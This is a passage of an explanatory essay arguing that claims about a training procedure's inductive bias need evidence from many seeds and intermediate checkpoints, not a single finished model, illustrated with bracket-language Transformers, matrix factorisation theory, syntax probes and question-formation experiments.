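# Inferring inductive bias from a finished model: why explanations of trained networks need evidence from training

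## What a finished model shows and what it leaves out

Interpretability research tries to explain how neural networks produce their outputs. In most studies, researchers examine a network after its training has ended, find a pattern inside it and describe what the pattern does. Some then conclude that training favours patterns of that kind, or that the network has the pattern because it needs it. Both conclusions are about the training process, but these researchers have examined only its end result.

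### Training a network and looking inside it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The weights usually start out random, so the first outputs are noise. Training runs the network on examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. An algorithm called gradient descent works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Trott's *How a model got its weights* gives the example of a language model that receives "I like my coffee with cream and" and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. If that word is "sugar", the loss is about 0.7 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 when the probability was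 0.01.

Training involves at least two random choices, the starting weights and the order of the examples. A number called the seed fixes these choices, and a second run with a different seed ends at different weights. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training, and most published research on language models uses only the final checkpoint.

Researchers have several tools for examining a checkpoint. They can train a probe, a small model that reads some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the network's internal activity. A good score shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, contain attention heads, which set how much each position in a text draws on other positions. Researchers can read these attention patterns directly. They can also remove or silence part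 of the network to see what changes, which is called ablation.

Trott and a co-author used two of these tools on ambiguous words such as "lamb", which means one thing after "marinated" and another after "friendly". In a very small language model, they found heads whose attention from "lamb" to the word before it rose at the same point in training when the model began to separate the two senses. Ablating these heads hurt the model's ability to tell the senses apart. The same ablation had no effect at early checkpoints, as expected if the model had not yet learned the distinction. In larger models the damage was smaller because other heads had a similar function. The final checkpoint alone would have shown the attention pattern and the damage, but not when either arose.

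### Inductive bias

A finite set of examples does not determine how to treat inputs outside it. Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with a learner that is learning which blocks are stable on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. "Small blue blocks are stable" and "cubes are stable" both fit these examples, but they classify a small blue sphere differently. Because the data fit both rules, something in the learner has to determine which one it adopts.

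The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this argument general in 1980. Suppose a learner accepts every rule that agrees with its examples and has no other reason to prefer one rule to another. If *k* inputs remain unseen and the label for each could be yes or no, there are 2^*k* ways to label them, all consistent with the examples. Any given unseen input is labelled yes in exactly half of these, so the learner has no basis for a prediction and can only repeat what it has already seen. Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples, as quoted by Gordon and desJardins. Every training procedure that generalises at all therefore has an inductive bias.

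Textbooks also define inductive bias logically. Lecture notes from Washington State University describe it as a minimal set of assertions that, combined with the training examples, let us deduce the learner's predictions. This definition works for a learner that always makes the same predictions when trained on the same data. A neural network's predictions can also depend on the random seed, so the definition needs probabilities.

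Let *T* stand for a training procedure: the architecture, the rule for drawing starting weights, the optimiser (the version of gradient descent in use), the objective that the loss measures, and the schedule. *T* takes training data *D* and a seed *s* and returns a function *f*, so that *f* = *T*(*D*, *s*). Draw the seed at random and the function becomes random too:

P_T(*f* | *D*) = the probability, over seeds *s*, that *T*(*D*, *s*) = *f*

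The inductive bias of *T* on *D* is the way this distribution assigns more probability to some functions than to others that fit *D* equally well. A single trained model is one draw from this distribution.

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) study a closely related quantity, the probability that an optimiser starting from random weights arrives at a given function when it reaches zero training error. They count two networks as the same function if both give the same labels to a fixed test set, even if their weights differ. To estimate the probabilities, they train between ten thousand and a million small networks and count how often each function appears.

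One finished model is weak evidence of what its training procedure usually produces. Suppose the procedure produces a model that follows rule A in some unknown share of runs, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally plausible beforehand. Observing one model that follows rule A then justifies 95% confidence only that the share exceeds 22%. If fifteen independent runs all produce models that follow rule A, that lower bound rises to 83%.

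For large models, even fifteen training runs take a lot of compute. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained Google's language model BERT 25 times with different random seeds, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. They did this because most published results about BERT were based on a small number of released checkpoints. Such results hold for the particular model tested, which they call the artifact, but may not hold for the procedure that produced it.

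### Three questions about one model

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained small Transformers to label strings of opening and closing brackets as valid or invalid. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules, like `(())`, or neither, like `(()`. The researchers then tested each model on held-out strings like `())(`, which satisfy only the counting rule, to find out which rule it had learned. The two rules disagree on many strings. All 184,756 strings with ten brackets of each kind satisfy the counting rule, but only 16,796 of them satisfy the nesting rule.

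Suppose one of these models rejects `())(`. The simplest question is **what the model computes**, and the finished model is enough to answer it. Its answers to a thousand held-out strings show whether it follows the nesting rule, and its internals also give hints. Li and colleagues looked for heads whose attention separates positions where closing brackets outnumber opening ones from all other positions. Models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule.

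An attention pattern can be a good clue to a model's behaviour without explaining how the model produces it. When the researchers flattened all the attention patterns, so that every head attended equally to all earlier positions, models whose heads consistently picked out violations got worse at applying the nesting rule. Models with another type of head, whose target depended on the state of the final bracket, got better at it. The presence of this second type predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though the heads themselves worked against it. On ordinary strings, the same ablation reduced accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and held-back strings were only weakly correlated (0.24). *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) shows that a Transformer can come close to the lowest possible loss on bracket languages with many different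 attention patterns, many of them meaningless to a human.

The final weights don't show why training produced that computation, because they are consistent with several explanations. The model may nest because of its depth. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, may have made the counting rule harder to sustain. The starting weights may have happened to lie near a nesting solution, or something the model learned early may have kept it from learning the counting rule. Choosing between these explanations requires looking at earlier checkpoints or training again with one factor changed.

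A finished model also doesn't show **what the same procedure would produce with other seeds or other data**. Li and colleagues could compare seeds because they trained 270 models, with 15 runs for each of 18 combinations of depth, number of heads and weight decay. One-layer models never learned to nest. Two- and three-layer models learned either rule, depending on their settings and seed, and the two-layer models nested more often. Weight decay pushed two-layer models towards nesting and three-layer models towards counting. A laboratory that had trained only two-layer models could have reported in good faith that weight decay favours hierarchical rules. Both rules fit the training data only because it lacked strings like `())(`. Enough labelled examples of such strings would have ruled out one of the rules.

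Answering one of the last two questions does not answer the other, though they are easy to confuse. A complete history of one training run explains that run, but finding the odds of nesting requires a tally over many seeds. The tally doesn't explain how any individual run reached its result, and it needs no intermediate checkpoints. Li and colleagues drew most of their conclusions from a large number of finished models.

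Larger models show the same spread. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) describes 100 copies of BERT that started from the same pre-trained weights and were trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test, but they varied widely in how they generalised beyond it. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) reports similar differences in several applications of machine learning, where choices that left ordinary test scores unchanged, such as the random seed, changed how models behaved on stress tests. A good test score therefore does not guarantee that another run would have produced the same model in the respects that matter.

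### Saphra's objection

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, named this faulty inference "interpretability creationism" in a 2023 essay of that title in the online magazine The Gradient. Her central claim is that finding a feature in a fully trained model is, taken alone, "hardly informative" about that model's inductive bias. She compares researchers who study only the final model with naturalists before Darwin, who explained animal traits without asking how the traits had come about. We know only from evolutionary history that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick is being tricked, and Europeans long believed it was being a good host. Saphra argues that researchers who find a tidy pattern in a trained network are similarly tempted to tell a just-so story, a plausible account of the pattern's purpose that nobody has tested against other accounts of its origin. The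 pattern may be left over from earlier in training, or it may be a side effect of something else.

The essay's best argument is a case from her own work. Her co-authors had trained text classifiers many times with different seeds, and the finished models fell into clusters that generalised in different ways. The group suspected that the runs had ended up in separate basins of the loss surface, which assigns a loss to every possible setting of the weights. A more mundane explanation that also fitted the data was that one cluster consisted of slow runs, which would have joined the better cluster with more training. The group needed earlier checkpoints, not just the finished models, to tell these explanations apart. Models near the centre of either cluster became more tightly bound to it during training, which supports the idea of basins. Some models crossed over to the better cluster, so the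 mundane explanation was also partly right.

Saphra limits her thesis in two ways. First, some claims need no training history. A static model is enough to establish that a certain neuron activates when a certain property is present, or that some kind of information remains accessible inside the network. She therefore leaves a good part of the first question about the bracket models to people who study finished models. Second, watching training is not enough to support causal claims, which require interventions, just as a biologist who studies antibiotic resistance has to expose bacteria to antibiotics. She asks only that anyone who analyses a property of a trained model run the same analysis on several intermediate checkpoints and see whether the explanation still holds.

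Saphra adds that this takes very little effort. That is true for models with available checkpoints, such as the MultiBERTs, which include 28 intermediate checkpoints for each of five runs, but it is mostly false for commercial models. In *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, a 2025 interview in Quanta Magazine, she says that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, even when they give some access to a model's internals, and that seeing more than one run of a large model is even rarer. She also says that most interpretability research is about how a model works, while hers is about why it works that way.

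### From a warning to a programme

Saphra wrote the essay for people who interpret models. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) extend the complaint to AI research in general in their position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*. The title borrows a film-making phrase for putting off problems during the shoot and repairing them in the edit. Their example is the image generator DALL-E 2, which drew mostly white men when users asked for a "CEO". OpenAI responded by adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests without telling them, which left the model's own tendency unchanged.

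The paper distinguishes between asking why a model gave a certain output for a certain input and asking why the model developed that behaviour. It accepts that answering the first question can be useful, for instance to a company that must vouch for a product, but argues that the answer is scientifically limited because it covers only one set of weights. An account of the training process would apply to every model the process can produce. The paper therefore calls on researchers to treat a model as a snapshot of something that changes over time, and to state explicitly what they are explaining. A researcher who averages over seeds treats differences between seeds as noise, but another researcher may want to explain those differences.

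Data attribution, which tries to trace a behaviour back to the training examples responsible for it, shows the confusion that can result when researchers leave that decision unstated. Some methods estimate what would generally change if one reshuffled the data and trained again, which corresponds to the third question about the bracket models. Others hold the actual run fixed and estimate how each example affected this particular model, which corresponds to the second. Biderman and colleagues complain that published work often confuses the two.

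They propose to judge progress by what researchers become able to do: predict a property of a model before its training ends, intervene while a run is going wrong, and finally design a procedure that reliably produces the property they want. They also caution that a curve fitted to past runs can predict the next run without explaining anything, so successful prediction suggests understanding but doesn't prove it. This caution applies to any claim about inductive bias.

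Biderman and colleagues accept that engineering has done very well without such a science, through large experiments and repairs after the fact, but they argue that these repairs do not reliably carry over to new cases. That seems right, but a position paper can only point to existing work, and this support is less independent than it looks because Saphra co-authored this paper, the bracket study and the MultiBERTs. The paper's evidence is also uneven. Researchers can forecast a large model's loss reasonably well from its size and computing budget, but nobody can yet reliably forecast which passages of its training data it will memorise, which Biderman and colleagues list among their open problems.

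## Why a trained model's properties do not reveal what its training favours

Researchers seldom write out the inference that Saphra objects to. In full, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The trained model has property F.
2. Training could have ended in a model without F.
3. Therefore, the training procedure favours F.

F is anything someone can find in a finished model, such as a nesting rule or an attention pattern. The conclusion concerns the whole distribution P_T(*f* | *D*), and it can be false even when both premises are true.

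The second premise requires a network that lacks F but fits the training data as well as the real one does. A network with random weights usually lacks F, but it doesn't meet this requirement because it doesn't fit the data. If every function that fits *D* has F, then any procedure that fits *D* will produce F, whatever its bias. For example, if the training strings already ruled out counting, a bracket model that nests is not evidence about the effect of depth or weight decay.

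Even when the data allow models both with and without F, one run may be unrepresentative, because another seed can lead to a model without F. If every seed leads to F, the procedure reliably reaches F on these data, but researchers who say that training favours F usually also expect F with other data or other starting weights. That expectation fails if the procedure favours some other property G, and models with G merely happen to have F in this case. This mistake is the hardest to notice because repeating the experiment doesn't reveal it.

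### A regression with two weights

One example is a model with two weights that predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ for an input (*x*₁, *x*₂). Its only training example is the input (1, 2) with target 5, so it fits the data whenever *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5. Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy this equation, and they form a line in the plane.

The loss ½(*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5)² has gradient (*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ − 5) · (1, 2), so every step of gradient descent changes *w*₂ by twice as much as *w*₁. Starting from (0, 0), the weights move through points of the form (*t*, 2*t*) until they reach (1, 2), which is on the line *w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 5, where the loss is zero. Of all the points on that line, (1, 2) has the smallest Euclidean norm, √(*w*₁² + *w*₂²), at about 2.24.

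Gradient descent is biased towards the solution nearest its start. Someone who saw only this result could instead conclude that it favours small weights, and every repetition from (0, 0) would support that conclusion, because the solution nearest to zero is also the smallest. When the weights start at (3, 0), they move through (3 + *t*, 2*t*) and reach the line at *t* = 0.4, at the point (3.4, 0.8). Its norm is 3.49, well above the minimum, but it is only 0.89 from the starting point, whereas (1, 2) is 2.83 away.

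The update rule also affects which solution training reaches. Some optimisers use only the sign of each gradient component. From (0, 0), they raise both weights equally and end at (5/3, 5/3), provided that the steps shrink enough to settle on the line. Another rule, coordinate descent, changes only the weight with the largest gradient component. Here that weight is always *w*₂, so training ends at (0, 2.5).

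| Update rule | Start | End | Prediction for input (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (3, 0) | (3.4, 0.8) | 3.4 |
| Sign of the gradient | (0, 0) | (5/3, 5/3) | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 0) | (0, 2.5) | 0 |

All four models predict 5 for the training input and have zero loss. Their predictions for (1, 0) differ because the training example doesn't determine the effect of *w*₁ alone.

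*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that the toy case's result for gradient descent holds for linear models with more weights than examples and a loss, such as squared error, that reaches its minimum at a finite prediction. If gradient descent fits the data, it ends at the solution with the smallest Euclidean distance from its start. As in the toy case, this is because each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in those directions. The step size and the number of examples per step do not change which solution it reaches, and neither does momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) if the weights start at zero.

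Gunasekar and colleagues show that steepest descent, a family of methods in which a chosen norm determines the direction of each step, does not in general reach the solution nearest the start in that norm. The other two rules belong to this family, and each seems to minimise its own measure of size. The sign-based steps reached the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, and coordinate descent reached the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. But in an experiment with three weights and two examples, Gunasekar and colleagues used a norm between the Euclidean norm and the sum of absolute values, and the endpoint depended on the step size. Even in the limit of infinitely small steps, it was not the solution nearest the start in that norm. A general rule inferred from the endpoints of the sign-based steps and coordinate descent would therefore have been wrong, even though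 it fitted both exactly.

Whether the starting weights affect the solution also depends on the loss. A common type of classification loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident, so the weights grow without limit and only their direction settles. For almost all data that a straight boundary can separate, gradient descent on such a loss approaches the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes, whatever the starting weights. With AdaGrad, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, the starting weights can still affect the result. Gradient descent therefore favours the solution nearest its start with one loss but not with another, which is why an inductive bias is a property of the whole training procedure.

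### How much one model should change a belief

Bayes' rule turns these gaps into numbers. Let B be the hypothesis that training favours F. After someone observes a model with F, the odds on B are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(F | B) / P(F | not B)

A high probability of F under the bias is therefore not enough. F must also be much less probable without the bias.

Suppose, for illustration, that the data nearly guarantee F, so that its probability is 0.95 with the bias and 0.90 without it. A researcher who initially gave B a probability of 0.50 should raise it to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.450), or about 0.51, after observing F. Five independent runs that all show F would raise it to only 0.57, and it would take 55 such runs to reach 0.95.

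If the training data don't determine whether a model learns F, the probability that a run shows F might be 0.9 with the bias (B) and 0.5 without it. One run that shows F then raises the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.64, and five such runs raise it to 0.95. This is why experiments on inductive bias combine ambiguous data with many seeds.

This calculation has only two hypotheses, so it leaves out the possibility that training favours G and produces F as a consequence. Suppose the prior probability is 0.25 for a bias towards F, 0.25 for a bias towards G and 0.50 for neither. If F appears with probability 0.9 under either bias and 0.5 with neither bias, five runs that all produce F reduce the probability of "neither" to 0.05 and raise the probability of each bias to about 0.47. Further runs with F bring both closer to 0.50 but cannot distinguish them, just as no number of runs from (0, 0)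 could distinguish "small weights" from "near the start". Distinguishing them requires a new experiment in which the two biases lead to different results.

The multiplication also assumes that the runs are independent. If a hundred copies of BERT start from the same pre-trained weights, any property they share may come from those weights, so the copies are not a hundred independent tests of what pre-training favours.

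### Matrix factorisation

Theorists studying a simple kind of neural network observed a property in finished models, conjectured that training favours that property, and found several years later that training favours something else.

The task is to fill the gaps in a table, such as one with a row for each viewer, a column for each film and ratings in some of the cells. If taste depends on only a few traits, the complete table, or matrix, is the sum of a few simple tables, each the product of one column of numbers and one row. The rank of the matrix is the smallest number of simple tables that add up to it. A matrix also has singular values, non-negative numbers that give the strength of its separate components. The rank equals the number of singular values above zero, and the nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. Finding the lowest-rank matrix that fits some observations can be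 very hard, but finding the one with the smallest nuclear norm is much easier and often gives the same matrix.

In matrix factorisation, the model is a product of two matrices, *W* = *W*₂*W*₁, equivalent to a two-layer network with no non-linear steps. Gradient descent adjusts both factors until the product matches the observed cells. If the factors are large enough, the product can be any matrix, so the architecture doesn't impose a low rank.

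Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* on a 50×50 matrix of rank 2. They gave the model 300 measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries, far too few to determine a general matrix of that size. Gradient descent on the factors still reconstructed the matrix well when it started close to zero and took small steps. Gradient descent on the entries themselves also fitted the measurements but reconstructed the matrix poorly. The measurements and the loss were the same, so the difference came from the factorisation.

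The finished matrices had a nuclear norm close to the lowest possible. Their nuclear norm was still low with only 25 measurements, too few for accurate reconstruction. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore conjectured that, as the starting point approaches zero and the steps become infinitely small, gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. They proved this for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that multiplying any two gives the same result in either order.

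This was much better evidence than a single finished model. The direct method fitted the same measurements with a higher nuclear norm, so the data did not require a low one. The researchers averaged over three random starts, which gave almost identical results. They also proved a special case and presented the general claim as a conjecture. However, they did not rule out a different bias that also leads to a low nuclear norm.

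#### Separating low norm from low rank

In *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019) looked for cases where that difference would show. They used random 100×100 matrices of rank 5 or 10 and varied the number of entries given to the model. When many entries are given, the true matrix has both the smallest nuclear norm and the lowest rank of any solution, so every method that recovers it appears to minimise the nuclear norm.

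With fewer visible cells, factorisation reached a solution with a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-norm solution and a lower effective rank, a smooth version of rank that gives little weight to very small singular values. These differences were larger for products of three matrices than for products of two. Arora and colleagues point out that the 2017 experiments already showed a gap between the nuclear norm reached and the minimum when measurements were scarce. The earlier plots didn't include effective rank, so they didn't show an alternative to the nuclear norm explanation.

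They also showed that the 2017 proof for commuting measurements works for a product of any number of matrices. This weakens the conjecture, because their experiments had shown that adding matrices changes the solution. A proof that gives the same answer for any number of matrices must cover only cases in which that difference is absent.

To explain the preference for low rank, Arora and colleagues worked out how each singular value σ changes during training. With *N* factors and a suitably balanced start, its speed is proportional to σ^(2 − 2/*N*) times the size of the loss gradient along that component. If two singular values are 1 and 0.01 and their gradients are equal, they move at the same speed without factorisation (*N* = 1). With two factors, the larger one moves 100 times as fast, and with three, about 464 times as fast. When the singular values start near zero, a few components therefore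 grow large while the others hardly move. This process does not involve the sum of the singular values.

#### A 2×2 counterexample

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a problem small enough to work by hand. The model sees three cells of a 2×2 matrix and must fill in the fourth, *x*:

[[*x*, 1], [1, 0]]

The product of the two singular values is the absolute value of the determinant. The determinant is *x* · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1, so the product is 1. The sum of their squares equals the sum of the squared entries, *x*² + 2. Hence (σ₁ + σ₂)² = *x*² + 4, and the nuclear norm, σ₁ + σ₂, is √(*x*² + 4).

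At *x* = 0, the nuclear norm has its minimum of 2 and both singular values are 1, so the matrix is as far from rank one as it can be. At *x* = 10, the nuclear norm is 10.2, but the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1. At *x* = 100, the smaller singular value is only 0.01. The matrix approaches rank one as *x* grows but never reaches it. A bias towards low nuclear norm should therefore keep *x* at 0, and a bias towards low rank should push it towards infinity.

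Razin and Cohen proved that *x* goes to infinity as the loss approaches zero if the product of the factors starts with a positive determinant. Training in infinitely small steps, again from a balanced start, never changes the determinant's sign. As the model fits the data, the off-diagonal entries approach 1 and the bottom-right entry, *d*, approaches 0. The determinant stays positive only if *x* · *d* is larger than the product of the off-diagonal entries, which is close to 1. Once *d* has shrunk to 0.01, *x* must be about 100 or more. Every other norm also grows without limit, so the idea fails for those norms too.

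Common random starts give a positive determinant with probability 0.5, and the theorem covers only runs that start that way. The result doesn't require the corner entry to be exactly 0. If the entry is 0.1, then *x* = 10 gives a rank-one matrix with nuclear norm 10.1, while the smallest nuclear norm is 2, at *x* = 0.1. A model that starts with a positive determinant and fits these data ends with *x* at 10 or above.

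Razin and Cohen note that their example does not strictly contradict the 2017 conjecture. The conjecture applies only when training converges to a finite matrix, which does not happen in their main example. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) gives an example in which training does converge. It uses a 4×4 matrix with six visible cells, two containing 1 and four containing a large number *R*. With *R* = 100, the solution with the smallest nuclear norm has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 400, while another solution has rank 1 and a nuclear norm of 20,002. Gradient descent converges to the rank-1 solution when its steps are infinitely small and its starting point approaches zero.

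#### A path instead of a quantity

Li, Luo and Lyu also proposed replacing the conjecture with an account they call greedy low-rank learning. When training starts near zero, it first strengthens the single component that lowers the loss fastest, until no further improvement is possible with a rank-one matrix. If that matrix doesn't fit the data, training adds the component that would now help most and adjusts the whole matrix again. This repeats until the model fits.

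When a model is trained on the whole matrix, a component with true strength μ appears at about time ln(1/α) / (2μ), where α is the strength at which every component starts. If α is one millionth and the two true strengths are 4 and 1, the stronger component appears at about time 1.7 and the weaker one at about 6.9. The model is therefore practically of rank one if training stops at time 4, but has rank two if it stops at time 10. Someone with only the finished matrix could not tell whether its low rank came from the data or from the length of training.

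Li, Luo and Lyu's proof that gradient descent follows this greedy path requires the starting values to approach zero, the steps to be infinitely small, and one direction at each stage to lower the loss faster than all others. They also tested this on a 20×20 matrix of rank 3 with 30% of its entries visible. Over 20 seeds for each starting size, gradient descent followed the greedy path more closely as the starting values shrank. With three or more factors, the starting values don't have to be nearly as small, which makes the account more relevant to ordinary training. The theory still covers only linear networks. Razin and Cohen found a similar tendency towards low rank in one class of non-linear networks, but they offered its extension to deep learning in general as a hypothesis.

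Part of the norm view still holds, including the proof for commuting measurements. In the simplest commuting case, where all the matrices are diagonal, the nuclear norm becomes a sum of absolute values. When there are enough measurements and they satisfy a regularity condition called the restricted isometry property, training recovers the low-rank matrix, and the two accounts agree. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the current position as one where recovery results hold under that condition but the conjecture is false in general. For the classification losses discussed above, Gunasekar and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if training settles into a stable direction, that direction satisfies a necessary condition for having the smallest nuclear norm among classifiers with a given margin. The result does not require a tiny initialisation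 or infinitely small steps.

Later work has refined the low-rank account. *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion* (2024) reports that the bias depends on how the visible cells connect, so describing it as "low rank" is incomplete without a description of the data. In *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization*, Hou, Sra and Yurtsever (2025) observe that the tendency towards approximately low rank persists when the factors grow without limit, a case that much of the theory excludes.

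### Syntax trees in word vectors

Researchers have no formula for the training of language models, so the same inference is harder to check. A well-known example concerns grammar. Linguists represent the structure of a sentence as a tree that links each word to the words it depends on. A language model represents each word in a sentence as a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects both the word and the words around it. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) asked whether the tree can be recovered from these vectors.

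Their probe learns a single linear transformation, which stretches and rotates the space of vectors in the same way for every sentence. Hewitt's account of the work, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, explains that linking each word to the word closest to it after the transformation gives a tree that approximates the one a linguist would draw. This worked for BERT and for ELMo, an earlier language model, but not for the baseline representations. A sufficiently flexible probe might learn to build trees from almost any input, so this probe's failure on the baselines makes it more likely that the syntactic information was already in the vectors of BERT and ELMo.

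This is good evidence that one can read trees from the finished models, but it does not show that training favours hierarchical representations, in which words combine into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Saphra, in The Gradient, gives a rival explanation. Words close together in a syntax tree also tend to occur together in text. In "My uncle drove me to a football match", the words "football" and "match" form a phrase and often occur together, whereas "uncle" and "football" are far apart in the tree and rarely occur together. A model that placed words closer together when they often co-occur might produce much the same tree without using grammar.

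In Bayesian terms, the probe's success is strong evidence that training favours hierarchy if the trees from such a model would be much worse, and weak evidence if they would be nearly as good. Saphra raises the possibility but doesn't test it, so her essay doesn't estimate the difference. A test would need sentences for which grammar and co-occurrence predict different distances between the vectors. Replacing "football match" with "parsnip match", for example, leaves the tree unchanged but removes the familiar pair. If the distances stayed the same over many such sentences, co-occurrence would be a poor explanation.

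Even that result would show only what the finished model represents. English has phrase structure, and perhaps no model can predict English words well without representing some of it. In that case, models with quite different biases would all learn the trees from the data. BERT and ELMo have different architectures, which makes the trees less likely to be a peculiarity of one design, but both learned from ordinary text, so this objection applies to both.

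Saphra thinks that some language models do work hierarchically, but she bases this on evidence from their training. Early in training, models mostly represent relations between nearby words. They then learn longer-distance relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases, which simple co-occurrence doesn't obviously explain. She also cites research by Lovering and co-authors on fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a new task. They found that how easily one could extract a feature before fine-tuning, together with an analysis of the new data, was more relevant to later performance than a probe of the final model.

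### When a finished model is strong evidence

A finished model is still some evidence of a bias, since any likelihood ratio above 1 raises the probability of the bias, and the ratio is sometimes very large. If F would appear in 90% of runs with the bias and in only 0.1% of runs without it, a single model with F raises the probability of the bias from 0.50 to 0.999.

In the matrix experiments, almost all 50×50 matrices that fit the 300 measurements have full rank, yet gradient descent on the factors ended close to a matrix of rank 2. One such run is already strong evidence that the procedure favours something associated with low rank. It gives no evidence about whether the procedure favours low nuclear norm or low rank itself, because minimising either would have given the same matrix. Whether a finished model is strong evidence therefore depends on which alternatives the researcher wants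 to exclude.

The strength of the evidence also depends on when the researcher chose F. If a researcher inspects a model for 100 unrelated properties, each with a 3% chance of appearing without any bias, the chance that at least one appears is about 95%. Reporting only that property and its 3% probability would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The calculation with one run in a thousand is valid only if someone specified the property before looking or has since tested it on a new run.

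Finished models give the most decisive evidence against claims that a training procedure always produces a certain result. Training can produce a property F if one model has it, but doesn't always produce F if another model lacks it. The endpoint (3.4, 0.8) refutes the claim that gradient descent always finds the smallest weights that fit the data.

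## How an inductive bias is measured

Researchers usually measure an inductive bias by training models with many seeds on data that fit two rules, A and B, and testing them on new items for which the rules disagree, as Li and colleagues did in their bracket study. A model's score is the share of these items on which its answers match rule A, from 0 if it always follows B to 1 if it always follows A. The distribution of scores across seeds estimates how likely the training procedure is to produce a model that follows each rule.

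This score is easy to misread. A model that hasn't learned the training task may score 0.5 by guessing. A score of 0 may mean that the model could not have learned A, in which case the experiment offered no choice between A and B. And if there are many ways to get an item wrong, a low score for A doesn't show that the model follows B.

### Two ways to form a question

In English, a statement becomes a yes-or-no question when an auxiliary verb such as "does" moves to the front. "The zebra does chuckle" has only one auxiliary, but "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle" has two. A linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, produces "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?" A hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main verb and produces the correct question, "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?" The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear sentences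 that distinguish the two rules, yet all learn the hierarchical one. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards it.

McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, trained networks on questions that fit both rules and tested them on sentences where the rules give different results. Most of the networks were recurrent, so they read a sentence one word at a time and updated an internal state after each word. They varied the unit that makes this update (the SRN, the GRU or the LSTM) and the type of attention. Content-based attention uses the content at each input position to decide which positions to pick, while location-based attention ignores that content. They also tried networks that combine words in the order given by a syntax tree.

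They trained each design 100 times with different seeds. They scored only the first word of each question because the networks made many unrelated errors later in the sentence. For most designs, over 98% of these first words were one of the two auxiliaries, so a low score indicates the linear rule. The table gives the median scores of four designs on this task and a second one.

| Network | Question formation | Verb tense |
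|---|---|---|
| SRN, content-based attention | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| GRU, location-based attention | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| LSTM, location-based attention | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Tree-based GRU with correct syntax trees | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The question scores were consistent with a hierarchical bias in this GRU and a linear bias in this LSTM. The second task was to change a verb from the past to the present tense. In "my zebra by the yaks swam", a hierarchical rule makes the verb agree with its subject, "zebra", and a linear rule makes it agree with the nearest noun, "yaks". Every network without syntax trees, including the GRU, followed the linear rule on this task. A general bias towards hierarchy therefore does not explain why the GRU moved the right auxiliary in questions, and McCoy and colleagues leave the cause open.

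The researchers found one contributing factor that has no obvious connection to grammar. A GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, whereas some of an LSTM's values can grow without limit, which may help the LSTM count word positions. Bounding the LSTM's values raised its median score on questions from 0.05 to 0.43, and removing the bound from the GRU lowered its score from 0.78 to 0.54.

The tree-based network can learn a linear rule. When McCoy and colleagues trained it on questions that fitted only that rule, it reached 100% accuracy on the first word. Its high score on ambiguous data therefore reflects a bias rather than a structural inability to learn the linear rule. This bias required the correct trees. With trees that always branch to the right, the network scored 0.05 on questions and 0.07 on tense. An ordinary GRU that received the correct structure as brackets in the text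 scored 0.35 on questions and 0.00 on tense.

### How the data affect the choice

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained Transformers on the question task and varied the data instead of the network. The task's standard training set also contains statements that the model only has to repeat. Some are centre-embedded, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "the keys that unlock the cabinet are here". In right-branching statements, the extra clause comes at the end.

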